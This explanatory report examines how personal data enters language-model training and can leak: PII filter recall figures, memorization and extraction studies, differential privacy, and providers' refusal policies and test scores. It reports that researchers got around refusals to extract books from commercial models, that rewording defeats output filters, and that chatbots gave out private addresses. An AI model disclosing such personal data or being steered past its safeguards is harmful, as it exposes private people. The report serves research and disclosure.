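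A couple of percentage points of recall make a large difference at the scale of a training set. If the data contains one billion pieces of PII, the filter misses about 19 million of them at 98.08 per cent recall. If Dorota's number appears ten times and each miss is independent, the chance that at least one copy gets through is 1 − 0.9808¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. The table repeats the calculation with other recall figures from the model card.

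| Test of Privacy Filter | Recall | Missed in one billion | Chance that at least one of ten copies gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k, corrected, counted by token | 98.1% | 19 million | 18% |
| PII-Masking-300k, average of the results by language | 96.1% | 39 million | 33% |
| Phone numbers with a clue just before them | 91.9% | 81 million | 57% |
| Phone numbers with a clue just after them | 57.4% | 426 million | over 99% |
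| Phone numbers with no clue | 31.8% | 682 million | over 99% |

The phone results come from short artificial texts in English. Those without a clue contain only the number, which a human reader might not recognise either. Real documents can have almost as little context, such as a concert programme that thanks "D. Wilk" and prints eleven digits beside her name without a word like "phone" or "call". Text extracted from a PDF can also contain stray spaces, and recall was 63 per cent in a separate test of oddly spaced items.

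The filter's misses are probably not independent. If ten directory sites copied the same entry in the same layout, the filter would tend to catch all ten copies or none, so the chance of any copy getting through would be closer to 2 per cent than to 18. The average number of copies left in the data would be the same, but whenever the filter failed, all ten would remain, and Kandpal and colleagues found that models are much more likely to memorize repeated text.

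### Unfamiliar text

De Bourcy and colleagues also tested the filter on SPY, a set of artificial medical consultations and legal questions. F1 fell to 54 per cent, then rose to 96 per cent after they fine-tuned the model on a tenth of SPY's training examples.

Part of that fall comes from a difference in definitions. SPY labels only information about the person asking the question, so masking anybody else's name counted as an error, even though Privacy Filter is meant to mask it. This helps explain why precision was 41 per cent. Recall was 80 per cent, partly because SPY includes unusual kinds of account number. Even so, a filter that misses a fifth of the PII in medical and legal questions would leave 200 million of every billion items in place. The quick recovery is encouraging for a hospital that can label a few hundred of its own documents, but it helps less with a web crawl, which contains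 many kinds of document.

An outside test also found wide variation. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) ran the released model on 32 benchmarks without fine-tuning. Recall was 85 per cent on a dataset from the makers of PII-Masking-300k, 70 per cent on another general PII dataset and 49 per cent on English financial documents. Uppala counted an item only if the filter marked its exact boundaries, so a name masked without its "Dr" was a miss. The real protection is therefore probably somewhat better than these numbers suggest. On the first of these datasets, Privacy Filter did about twice as well as Presidio, Microsoft's widely used open-source tool, with an F1 of 86 per cent against 43.

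For personal names in Ukrainian and Persian, F1 was below 4 per cent. Those texts were encyclopedic and probably named many public figures, whom the filter is supposed to leave alone. But languages in Latin script averaged 21 per cent on the same kind of text, so the exception for public figures is unlikely to explain the whole gap. OpenAI's own artificial tests gave much better results for Russian and Arabic, with recall of 89 and 86 per cent. The headline score therefore gives little assurance that the filter will catch personal details in Ukrainian text.

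Benchmarks for detecting PII differ in what they count as PII. Hsu and Berlin of Cisco relabelled two of them under a single set of definitions in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026). In five categories of one dataset, they rejected between 59 and 86 per cent of the items originally marked as PII, usually because nothing in the text showed what the item was. For example, the dataset counted "YV9022888" as a passport number in a sentence that only reminded someone to bring it. Two AI judges agreed with the new labels in only about 70 per cent of a sample of these disputes, so the original labels were not all wrong. A filter's score on such a benchmark therefore depends partly on how closely it matches the labellers' judgments about what counts as PII.

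None of these results describes the filter OpenAI itself uses. The company says it uses a fine-tuned version in its own work, and de Bourcy and colleagues mention an internal version with separate labels for public and private information. Fine-tuning helped so much on SPY that this version may well be better on OpenAI's data. But OpenAI gives no scores for it and does not say whether it favours recall or precision when masking training data.

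### Names that models overlook

Uncommon names are a particular weakness. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) built a test called AMBENCH from about 12,000 real names that are one letter away from the name of a place, organization, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. For example, Albanir, a rare Brazilian name, differs from Albania by one letter. The researchers put the names into short passages that could be about either a person or a thing, and asked 12 language models to pick out the PII.

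The models found nearly all of the popular American first names, but their recall was typically 20 to 40 per cent lower for ambiguous names. GPT-5 found 97 per cent of the popular names, 72 per cent of the ambiguous ones and 12 per cent of names that resemble minerals. The same model could also recognise a name in one passage and miss it in another, similarly structured passage.

Pham and colleagues wrote the passages to be confusing, and human volunteers recognised only about two thirds of the difficult names they were shown. AMBENCH therefore shows how badly detection can fail, but gives little evidence of how often it fails in ordinary text. It didn't test Privacy Filter, which may have a similar weakness, since de Bourcy and colleagues list uncommon names and regional naming customs among the things it may miss. A GPT-5 model also labelled some of Privacy Filter's training data, and may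 have passed on its own errors. If Privacy Filter does have this weakness, it would protect someone named Williams better than someone named Albanir.

### Private facts that are not PII

A filter that caught everything in all eight categories would still let through the sentence about the piano tuner with Parkinson's disease. *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI, suggests that this gap matters. The researchers created 5,000 artificial medical records and added 100 more that each included an invented medicine, such as "Mabsartinib". Some of the added records appeared once and others up to 64 times. The researchers masked the records with Privacy Filter, fine-tuned two models on them, and measured the probability each model gave to the invented medicine when prompted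 with the start of the record or a question about the patient.

The filter left medicines in the records, and models trained on masked records generally learned them about as well as models trained on unmasked ones. This doesn't quite show that a stranger could find out what a given patient takes, because a model may learn an unusual word without connecting it to a name it never saw. But a rare illness or treatment can identify someone without a name.

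Zhao and colleagues got better results by instructing a language model to rewrite each record and replace any rare detail with a plausible invented one. Models trained on the rewritten records leaked much less and learned nearly as much about medicine as models trained on the originals. The method offers no mathematical guarantee, and a large model has to rewrite every document, which would be expensive for trillions of words. It would also suit encyclopedias poorly, because their rare details are often the information readers need.

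### One person's data can expose another's

Removing one person's details can also affect people who didn't ask for theirs to be removed. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, took real email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of a bankrupt company's email, and inserted each one once into Wikipedia text. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on this text, gave it 25,000 prompts and recorded which addresses it produced. Then they deleted those addresses from the data and fine-tuned the original model again.

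The deleted addresses no longer came out, but others appeared for the first time. The researchers repeated the process, and the same prompts stopped producing addresses only after the fourth round of deletions. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. To check how much of this was due to randomness in training, they retrained five models without deleting anything, and these revealed fewer new addresses. The newly exposed addresses seem to have been close to memorized from the start, since they were already more predictable to the first model than those that never came out.

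A filter that removes most PII should still help, even for people whose details it misses. In another experiment, Borkar and colleagues added addresses to the training data in stages and found that this usually made the earlier ones easier to extract, in one case by a factor of about 7.5. The model trained on all the addresses yielded 283 of them, and the model trained on half yielded 57. The danger is greater when a developer deletes a few people's data and checks only that those details are gone, as might happen after an erasure request.

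The researchers tested models that are small by current standards and studied only email addresses in fine-tuning, so the factor of 7.5 can't be assumed to hold for commercial chatbots. The layered effect itself has more support, because Borkar and colleagues cite earlier work that also found it in image classifiers.

### The cost of masking too much

A developer could protect Dorota better by setting the filter to mask more, but it would then also mask more useful, harmless text. A language model trained on text in which Marie Curie's name was always replaced by a placeholder could not learn who discovered radium. OpenAI says its in-house filter can tell a famous scientist's biography from a private individual's contact details, and its internal labels separate private addresses from public ones, such as an official state residence. But de Bourcy and colleagues warn that the released model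 sometimes masks public entities and places when the context is unclear. In most of the PII datasets for which Uppala gives a breakdown, between 46 and 69 per cent of what the released model flagged did not match an item marked as personal information, though strict matching and differing definitions account for some of that.

How much a language model loses from masking depends heavily on the category of information. It loses almost nothing if it never learns a phone number, and a chatbot with search can look up a helpline. Masking names and dates removes more useful knowledge, because history, science and politics are full of them. It would be sensible to mask numbers aggressively and names more sparingly. The released filter's six settings apply to spans of every category, so a developer would have to fine-tune the filter or add its own rules to do this.

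Many people are neither famous nor entirely private. A town councillor has an official phone number and a home one, and a person who was once in the news may have been out of it for twenty years. Hsu and Berlin point out that datasets differ on whether a business phone number should count as PII. Dorota uses one mobile for her piano-tuning customers and her family. A filter that doesn't define business numbers as PII could correctly classify hers as a business number and leave it in the training data.

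## Can a trained model still reveal personal data it learned?

If a PII filter misses Dorota's number, the model trains on it. Anthropic's notice on model training says that "Models do not store text like a database", and OpenAI writes that its models "don't store data like a database". Both statements are literally true. A database keeps each record in a known place, where an operator can look it up by name, correct it or delete it. A language model has only its weights, and nobody can simply look up Dorota's number in them.

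But the comparison is about how a model stores information, and Dorota's concern is whether the model can reveal her number. On that point, OpenAI's help page goes further, comparing ChatGPT to a teacher who can explain ideas "without memorizing or reproducing the original materials verbatim". This is wrong as a general description. Google is more careful in a footnote to *VaultGemma* (2025), its technical report on a model built for privacy. The footnote avoids the word "contains" but accepts that a model memorizes attributes of its training data and can sometimes generate that data.

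### How researchers measure memorization

At each step, a model gives every possible next token a probability. The chance that it writes out a whole passage *y* after a prompt *p* is the product of the chances for each token:

q(y | p) = q(y₁ | p) × q(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × q(yₙ | p, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If a model gives each correct token of a 50-token passage a probability of 99 per cent, it produces the whole passage about 61 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per token, this falls to about 0.5 per cent, and at 50 per cent, to less than one in a quadrillion. A model is therefore likely to reproduce a long passage word for word only if it gives every token a probability close to 100 per cent, which is rare for text that was not in its training data. A phone number is shorter, so the probabilities can be lower. If the number takes up four tokens, a model that gives each one 90 per cent produces it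 about two times in three.

The standard test gives the model 50 tokens from a passage in its training data and checks whether it produces the next 50, which is about 38 words. Google counts a perfect match as exact memorization, and a match with up to a tenth of the text changed as approximate memorization.

A developer can easily run this test on its own training data, and Google publishes some results. *Gemma 2* (2024), the report on a family of open models, gives memorization rates below 0.1 per cent. Even a rate of 0.05 per cent would mean 65 million memorized passages, because Google trained the largest Gemma 2 model on 13 trillion tokens, or 130 billion passages of 100 tokens.

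Google also used software to check the memorized outputs for personal information. For Gemma 2, it found no highly sensitive details and very few of lower sensitivity. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report no personal information in memorized outputs. The Gemini test used more than 700,000 documents. These results are more encouraging because the software tends to flag too much, but it had few outputs to inspect. If 0.1 per cent of 700,000 passages matched, there were 700 memorized outputs, and finding nothing in them is compatible with a true share containing personal information of up to about 0.4 per cent. Google concludes only that the rate is below what it could detect.

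The 50-token test is also a poor measure of whether a model reveals personal details. It would miss a model that gave Dorota's number correctly but reworded the sentence around it. It can also overstate the risk, because it gives the model the exact preceding text from the concert programme, which a stranger looking for Dorota would seldom have.

Tests on shorter strings have a different problem, because a model can often guess them. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave the open model OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked only the next ten tokens. The model got them right for 7.5 per cent of passages from its training data, but also for about 1.8 per cent of comparable passages it had never seen. About 24 per cent of the apparent memorization was therefore ordinary prediction. Cooper and colleagues conclude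 that anyone claiming memorization should also run the same test on similar text from outside the training data.

They also found that a model can have memorized text that nobody can extract. For books and the open model Llama 3.1 70B, a 50-token passage with a probability of only 10⁻²¹ could still be too likely for the model never to have seen it. Getting the model to produce that passage would take about 30,000 years at a billion attempts a second. So a developer that tries and fails to extract Dorota's number has not shown that the model never learned it.

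### Repetition and model size

Kandpal and colleagues found that repetition makes memorization much more likely. Larger models also memorize more. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) took thousands of contact details from web pages in the Pile, a public training set. They gave each model the 200 tokens before a contact detail and counted how often it completed the detail correctly. Three of the models are known to have been trained on the Pile.

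| Model | Parameters | Email addresses recovered, of 4,695 | Phone numbers recovered, of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 1.3 billion | 267 (5.7%) | 138 (4.6%) |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 2.7 billion | 442 (9.4%) | 256 (8.5%) |
| GPT-J 6B | 6 billion | 726 (15.5%) | 495 (16.5%) |

The share of phone numbers nearly doubled with each step up in size. Some of the email addresses may be guesses, because an address can often be worked out from a page that names the person and their employer. Phone numbers are much harder to guess, unless the same number also appears earlier on the page.

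This trend can't be assumed to hold for today's much larger commercial models, because their developers prepare the data differently. Google found only a marginal difference in memorization between Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, although the 1-billion-parameter model memorized less. Memorization rates have also fallen from one generation of Google's models to the next.

In an early experiment on GPT-2, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) identified 604 memorized passages, 16 of which contained private individuals' contact details. Some of the memorized text had appeared in only a few training documents. In a more recent test, *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), GPT-J produced on average 374 different email addresses from the Enron messages in its training data over 5,000 attempts. The researchers checked every address against those messages because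 models readily make up realistic addresses.

Models often invent details. When Nazare and colleagues translated the surrounding text into French, the small open model Llama 3.2 3B answered with a phone number 2,108 times and was right 111 times. About 95 per cent of the numbers were wrong, and some of those may belong to other people. This could explain the calls that Fernando, the Spanish engineer, received.

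### Books from four commercial models

All these models are small and open, and most of them have had little or no training in refusing requests. Commercial chatbots are harder to test, because outsiders don't know what is in their training data and the chatbots don't simply continue a passage. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on thirteen books in August and September 2025. To avoid counting chance matches, they counted only near-exact runs of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

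| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact run, in words | Did the researchers have to get around a safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 | No |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 | No |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 | Yes |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94 per cent of three other books, including George Orwell's *1984*. GPT-4.1 was the hardest to start and refused to continue after the first chapter, but the 4 per cent it reproduced still came to about 3,200 words. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the developers had trained all four models, and recovered none of it.

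These figures can't be used to rank the developers, because Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the settings separately for each model and mostly report the single run that recovered the most. They also decline to compare the models' overall risk. Most experiments recovered 10 per cent of a book or less, so the high figures are exceptions. The researchers had mostly chosen books that they knew another model had memorized heavily. They told the four developers in September 2025, and in December the procedure still worked on some of the systems. All four developers have since released newer models, and these figures are no guide to how much those would reveal.

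The study bears on the comparison with a database because it shows that a commercial model can hold most of a novel in its weights closely enough to write it out again. Ahmed and colleagues report that a German court, in a case against OpenAI, found that text memorized in a model can itself be an infringing copy. That ruling concerns copyright and was under appeal when they wrote.

The study is much weaker evidence about personal facts. Copies and quotations of *Harry Potter* are all over the web, while Dorota's number may be on a single page. Developers also try to mask phone numbers before training, but have no such reason to mask a novel. Finally, each recovered page of a long book gives the model context for continuing with the next, and a phone number has no comparable text leading up to it.

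A closer parallel would be a news agency's report of a court case, with the defendant's name, age and street, that a hundred local papers printed almost word for word. The defendant is no more famous than Dorota, but their details are repeated often enough to make memorization likely. Ahmed and colleagues didn't test this kind of text, and their 100-word threshold would miss output that gave only the name and street.

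### What models associate with a name

*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) directly tests which personal facts a model connects with a person's name, using a browser tool called the Language Model Privacy Probe (LMP2). Users enter their name and the true answers for the features they want to check. The tool asks the model to complete the last word of sentences such as "Harry Potter's residence is Ho". It tries up to five wordings of each sentence, with the first two letters of the true answer and with 20 random pairs of letters. It then ranks the completed words by how often they came up and how probable they were, after adjusting for what the model would answer about an unnamed person.

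The researchers first tested the method on eight models, using 100 famous people's names, 100 invented names and 50 personal features such as eye colour, occupation and date of birth. The models favoured one answer more strongly for the famous people than for the invented ones, and the larger commercial models were more accurate. The average F1 score was 0.54 for Grok-3 and 0.47 for GPT-5, compared with 0.16 for Ministral 8B, a small open model.

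Then 303 adults from 19 EU countries used the tool on themselves, with GPT-4o as the only model. Across all the features that people selected, GPT-4o was right 45 per cent of the time. It was right at least 60 per cent of the time for 11 of the 50 features. Its accuracy was 94.4 per cent for sex or gender, 82.9 per cent for sexual orientation, 77.8 per cent for native language, and about 74 per cent for both hair colour and eye colour.

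Much of GPT-4o's success probably came from guessing rather than from having read about the participants. A first name usually reveals a person's sex, and a surname often suggests their native language. In a follow-up paper, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) report that accuracy was 50.3 per cent for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28.4 per cent for the others. A model can also score well by guessing the most common answer. If four in five participants were heterosexual, a model that gave this answer for everyone would score 80 per cent.

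Staufer and Morehouse point out that GPT-4o also did well on less common traits such as blue eyes, so it cannot have given the most common answer each time. But the tool had supplied the first two letters of the answer, and few eye colours begin with "bl". The tool also uses random pairs of letters to allow for wrong answers, but most of these pairs don't begin any eye colour, and they seem to make little difference. In a check on famous people, the tool counted between 53 and 54 per cent of facts as memorized whether it used 50 random pairs or none. The comparison with an unnamed person should remove some of the advantage of having the first two letters, but a fairer test would give the model no part of the answer.

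A correct answer is much stronger evidence that a model has memorised personal data when the answer is hard to guess. The chance of guessing a full date of birth at random is below one in 35,000, so a model that correctly gives a public figure's date of birth has almost certainly seen it. The audit has little evidence of this kind about ordinary people. Fewer than 3 per cent of the participants chose to test their phone number or a medical condition, although these were among the details that worried people most in an earlier survey. When asked for a phone number, several models answered "+1", the North American dialling code, with high confidence.

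Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell from the output alone whether a model memorized, inferred or guessed a personal detail. A developer could in principle remove a memorized phone number, but if a model infers someone's religion from their surname, there is no record of that person to remove. The guess can still harm them, whether it is right or wrong. Participants did not regard 87 per cent of the outputs as privacy violations, yet 72 per cent of participants wanted to be able to correct or erase what the model generated about them.

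### Training models not to repeat text

Developers also try to stop a model from repeating what it has memorized. OpenAI (2025) says it uses post-training for this, but gives no test results. Anthropic mentions two steps before training, removing repeated text and "randomizing certain sequences", and says these can make a model less likely to reproduce memorized text. It doesn't say which sequences it randomizes.

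In post-training, a developer can reward the model for declining to recite a text or for summarizing it instead. The memorized text can stay in the weights, so GPT-4.1 may have memorized the second chapter of *Harry Potter* even though it refused to continue after the first. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) shows that later fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can make a model reproduce long stretches of copyrighted books again.

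A provider can add a filter that checks the output as the model writes it, using a compact index of training passages to block any word that would complete a long exact copy of one. Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that did this perfectly in 2022. But according to *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), they found that small changes in the style of the request were enough to get the memorized information in a slightly different form.

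Missing near-copies is a more serious weakness for personal data than for novels. A paraphrased chapter of *Harry Potter* loses most of its author's wording, but a reworded sentence that contains Ms Wilk's eleven-digit phone number still discloses the number. A filter that looks for copies of 50 tokens would let the number through even in its original sentence if the surrounding text differed. A filter that looks for copies of four or five tokens would catch the number but also block many ordinary phrases. Google found that approximate memorization was about 24 times as common as exact memorization in Gemma 3, which illustrates how much an exact match can miss.

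Rewording a prompt can also reduce how much personal data a model reveals. When Nazare and colleagues paraphrased the text that came before an email address or a social media handle, the models recovered only about a quarter to a third as many as with the original wording. Faithful translation reduced recovery less in models trained on many languages. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, gave 91 per cent as many handles in Italian as in English, though only 27 per cent as many phone numbers. A developer that tests its safeguards only in English could therefore miss some of the personal data its model reveals in other languages.

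### Differential privacy

Filters and refusals act on the output, after the model has learned the number. Differential privacy instead limits how much the model can learn from any one record. A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible trained models:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

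Training involves chance, so the same data can lead to different models. The inequality requires that adding or removing one record hardly changes how likely each outcome is. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. The term δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

Let S be the set of all models that would give out Dorota's number. Suppose a model trained without the concert programme would produce the number by chance one time in a billion. With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.39, so a model trained with the programme would reveal it at most about 7.39 times in a billion, plus δ. This limit holds whatever questions someone asks the model, even if they have its weights.

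The same factor limits how much membership inference can reveal about whether a record was in the training data. Suppose an observer initially puts the chance at 1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 99. Ignoring δ, studying the model can raise these odds to at most 7.39 to 99, a probability of about 6.9 per cent. An observer who starts at 50 per cent could reach 88 per cent, so ε = 2 is a meaningful limit but not a very strict one.

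Developers usually achieve this with DP-SGD. In ordinary training, each example contributes a change to the model's weights. DP-SGD limits each change to a fixed maximum size, so that no example can have an unusually large effect. It then adds the changes together, mixes in random noise and updates the weights. The model can still learn patterns that occur in thousands of examples, but the noise mostly hides details that appear in only one.

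### A passage or a person

Google used this method for VaultGemma, an open model with 1 billion parameters that it released in September 2025. It trained the model from the start with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, on the same 13 trillion tokens as its largest Gemma 2 model. The protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may hold several short documents or part of a long one.

The guarantee therefore applies to each sequence rather than to each person. If Dorota's number is in ten sequences, each counts as a separate record, and the limit for all ten together is weaker because ε grows in proportion to the number of records. The table shows how far an observer's belief could rise from 1 per cent, again ignoring δ.

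| Sequences that contain the number | Combined ε | Highest possible belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6.9% |
| 2 | 4 | 36% |
| 3 | 6 | 80% |
| 7 | 14 | 99.99% |

These are upper limits, and a real observer would probably learn much less. But with seven copies, the mathematical guarantee is too weak to be useful. Even a page that appears only once on the web could have seven copies in the training data, because Google sampled some documents up to seven times, though for most sources it was fewer than three.

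To protect a whole person rather than single passages, a developer would have to treat everything about Dorota as one record. It would need to know which pages mention her, including those that describe her only as "the piano tuner in Aldermouth". Nobody can sort trillions of words from the web by person, and trying to do so would mean building the files on individuals that OpenAI says it does not create.

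Google ran the 50-token test on VaultGemma with about a million training samples and detected no memorization, exact or approximate. All the Gemma models it had trained without differential privacy showed some. Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that the test probably misses the sequences a model is most likely to memorize. Google sampled evenly across its sources, so heavily repeated text, which the guarantee protects least, may make up only a small part of the sample.

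### What the protection costs

Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that the added noise makes training less stable. A developer can compensate by averaging over more examples at a time, and Google used about 518,000 sequences for each update. Even so, the model is much weaker than an ordinary one of its size. The table compares it with Gemma 3 1B and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The last row, from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), gives the average share of factual claims that were correct when the models wrote about science.

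| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how an everyday scene continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Accuracy of claims about science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

Google says VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Part of its gap with Gemma 3 may have other causes, since VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 data and training recipe. The largest relative loss is in general knowledge, as expected, because the noise added during training does not distinguish private facts from useful ones. It hides an obscure historical date found on a single web page just as it hides a phone number found on one.

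There is no public evidence that any leading model uses differential privacy in pretraining. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists it among the safeguards when describing its training, and a company that had accepted the method's drawbacks to get a mathematical guarantee would have good reason to advertise it. Google's VaultGemma, with 1 billion parameters, was at its release the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start, and Google presented it mainly as a basis for further research.

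A developer could apply the method only to fine-tuning, which takes less compute. Google warns that this can create "a false sense of security", because the model may already have memorized personal details in pretraining. The method would suit users' conversations better than web pages, because a provider knows which chats come from the same account and could protect each user by treating all of their chats as a single record. But if ten customers had each pasted Dorota's number into a chat, the number would appear in ten records.

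## Do models refuse to give out private information, and whom does that protect?

A stranger who asks a chatbot for Dorota's number may not get it, even if the number is in the model's weights or on a page the chatbot can fetch, because developers train their models to decline. During post-training, staff write a policy on what the model may disclose and gather requests that test it. The model writes many answers, a grader (often another model) scores each one against the policy, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely.

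OpenAI used to train its models either to help fully or to refuse, depending on whether its policy allowed the request. This worked poorly when people hid their intent, so for GPT-5 OpenAI switched to "safe-completions", which trains the model to help as far as the policy permits, based on the safety of its answer rather than of the request. This suits subjects like biology, where a general answer can be safe even if a detailed one would be dangerous. It helps less with privacy, because a model can't give out a phone number in general terms. It can at most suggest another way to reach the person.

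### The published rules

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The October 2025 version requires them to refuse requests for a person's private or sensitive details, even if those details are already on the web (OpenAI, 2025). The rule ranks at the top level of the document, so neither users nor companies that build on the model can switch it off. What counts as private depends partly on context. For public figures, the model should provide information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm.

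| Request | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| The office phone number and email address of Toronto's mayor | Give them |
| The mayor's personal mobile number | Decline, and offer the office's details |
| Estate agents in Plano, Texas | List them with their contact details |
| The emails, home addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and card details of everyone at a company | Withhold the private details, and suggest another way to propose a partnership |

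A flat refusal would break OpenAI's rules in every case except the mayor's mobile.

Dorota is in much the same position as the estate agents. She is self-employed and customers reach her on her mobile, so a model that gave the number to someone looking for a piano tuner would be following the rules. It would also be following them if it gave the number to a former partner who knew what she did for a living. The rules protect Fernando, the Spanish engineer who kept getting calls meant for businesses, even less, because they don't stop a chatbot from giving out his number if it mistakes it for a pharmacy's.

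OpenAI makes an exception for text that users supply, which the model may rework even if it contains sensitive personal data. The woman who pasted in her sister's medical letter could therefore have it summarized or translated. Most people would probably want that, but it means the model's refusals don't protect the sister's privacy.

OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, reorganising it in October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimizing harm (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with an earlier one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He reports that OpenAI now places more emphasis on the exposure of private personal information when explaining the purpose of its top-level rules.

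Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. The January 2026 version lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among many values that Claude should weigh. Anthropic's firmer prohibitions are in its usage policy, which binds customers. The September 2025 policy forbids them to gather non-public contact details, health data or biometric data without permission, or to track someone's location without consent, and it mentions facial recognition by name. If a stranger uploads a photograph of Dorota and asks who she is, the policy protects her only if Claude declines to answer or Anthropic notices the breach.

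### OpenAI's tests of refusal

GPT-4o could take speech as input, so a user could play it a recording and ask who was talking. OpenAI trained it to refuse such requests but still name the person behind a famous quotation. According to OpenAI's 2024 system card for the model, an early version refused in 83 per cent of the cases where it should have, and complied in 70 per cent of the cases where it should have. For the released version, the figures were 98 and 83 per cent.

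The other test covered questions about a speaker's traits. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to refuse questions that cannot be answered from a voice, such as those about the speaker's religion or intelligence, and to hedge its answers to questions about accent. The released model behaved as intended 84 per cent of the time, up from 60 per cent for the early version.

OpenAI reported both wrongful answers and wrongful refusals for speaker identification, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100 per cent on one measure and zero on the other. The company's 2025 scores for written requests use only "not_unsafe", the share of answers that contain nothing OpenAI's policy disallows, so a model could get a perfect score by refusing every request.

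The GPT-5 system card includes two test sets. The older, easier set has two categories for personal data, and OpenAI attributed the small differences between GPT-5 and its predecessor o3 on this set to noise. The harder set, called Production Benchmarks, consists of conversations modelled on difficult cases from real use, often with several turns. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports personal-data scores on the harder set of 0.966 for GPT-5 Thinking and 1.000 for GPT-5.1 Thinking. Among the faster "Instant" models, the August 2025 version scored 0.966 and the two later ones scored 1.000. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored much lower on harassment, at 0.747.

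Another language model grades the answers. It can detect a phone number in an answer, but the conversation alone may not show whether the number belongs to a shop or to somebody's home. OpenAI found that a different grader, which checks facts, agreed with human judges 75 per cent of the time, but it gives no such figure alongside the personal-data scores.

### How much a perfect score proves

A score of 1.000 means that the grader found no failures, and how reassuring that is depends on the number of tests. If a model fails each test with probability p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

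p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Tests passed without a failure | Failure rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 29 | up to about 10% |
| 100 | up to about 3% |
| 1,000 | up to about 0.3% |
| 10,000 | up to about 0.03% |

OpenAI does not say how many personal-data tests it used. A score of 0.966 could come from as few as 29 tests with one failure, or from some larger sets. If there were only 29, the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 could easily be luck, because a model with a one-in-29 chance of failing each test would still pass all of them about 36 per cent of the time.

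OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average use. The failure rate for ordinary requests is probably lower. But someone determined to get a private address won't make an ordinary request, and can ask more than once. If a model gave out the address in one of every hundred attempts, and the attempts were independent, a person who tried 50 times would have about a 40 per cent chance of getting it.

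OpenAI tests its models against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals, but personal data is not a category in the jailbreak tests for GPT-5 or GPT-6 Astra. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reports results for non-violent crime, violence, sexual content, and a combined category of abuse, disinformation and hate. The fixed set of jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra covers biological risks, violence and cybersecurity. The image tests for GPT-5.1 also have no category for identifying people from photographs.

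OpenAI changed its main metric again for Astra. It now reports a "safe completion rate", which covers the model's actions as well as its words, and also measures how often the model refuses harmless requests. OpenAI reports that Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol in all its safety evaluations, but in discussing the difficult conversations it singles out self-harm and violence, not personal data. It also warns against directly comparing the new scores with those in earlier cards, so the 1.000 from November 2025 cannot be used to judge whether Astra protects personal data better.

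Refusals also fail outside the tests. ChatGPT gave out Novak's old address, although OpenAI's rule covers private details that are already online. In Futurism's trial, Grok gave out private individuals' current addresses.

### Facts that nobody wrote down

A request for a home address is easy to recognise, but it's harder to write a rule for private facts that a model infers from other information. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, borrow an example from earlier research, in which a blogger complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" and about the price of a 34D bra, and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A model can infer that the blogger is a woman of about 45 to 50 who lives in Melbourne, which is known for hook turns, even though she stated none of this.

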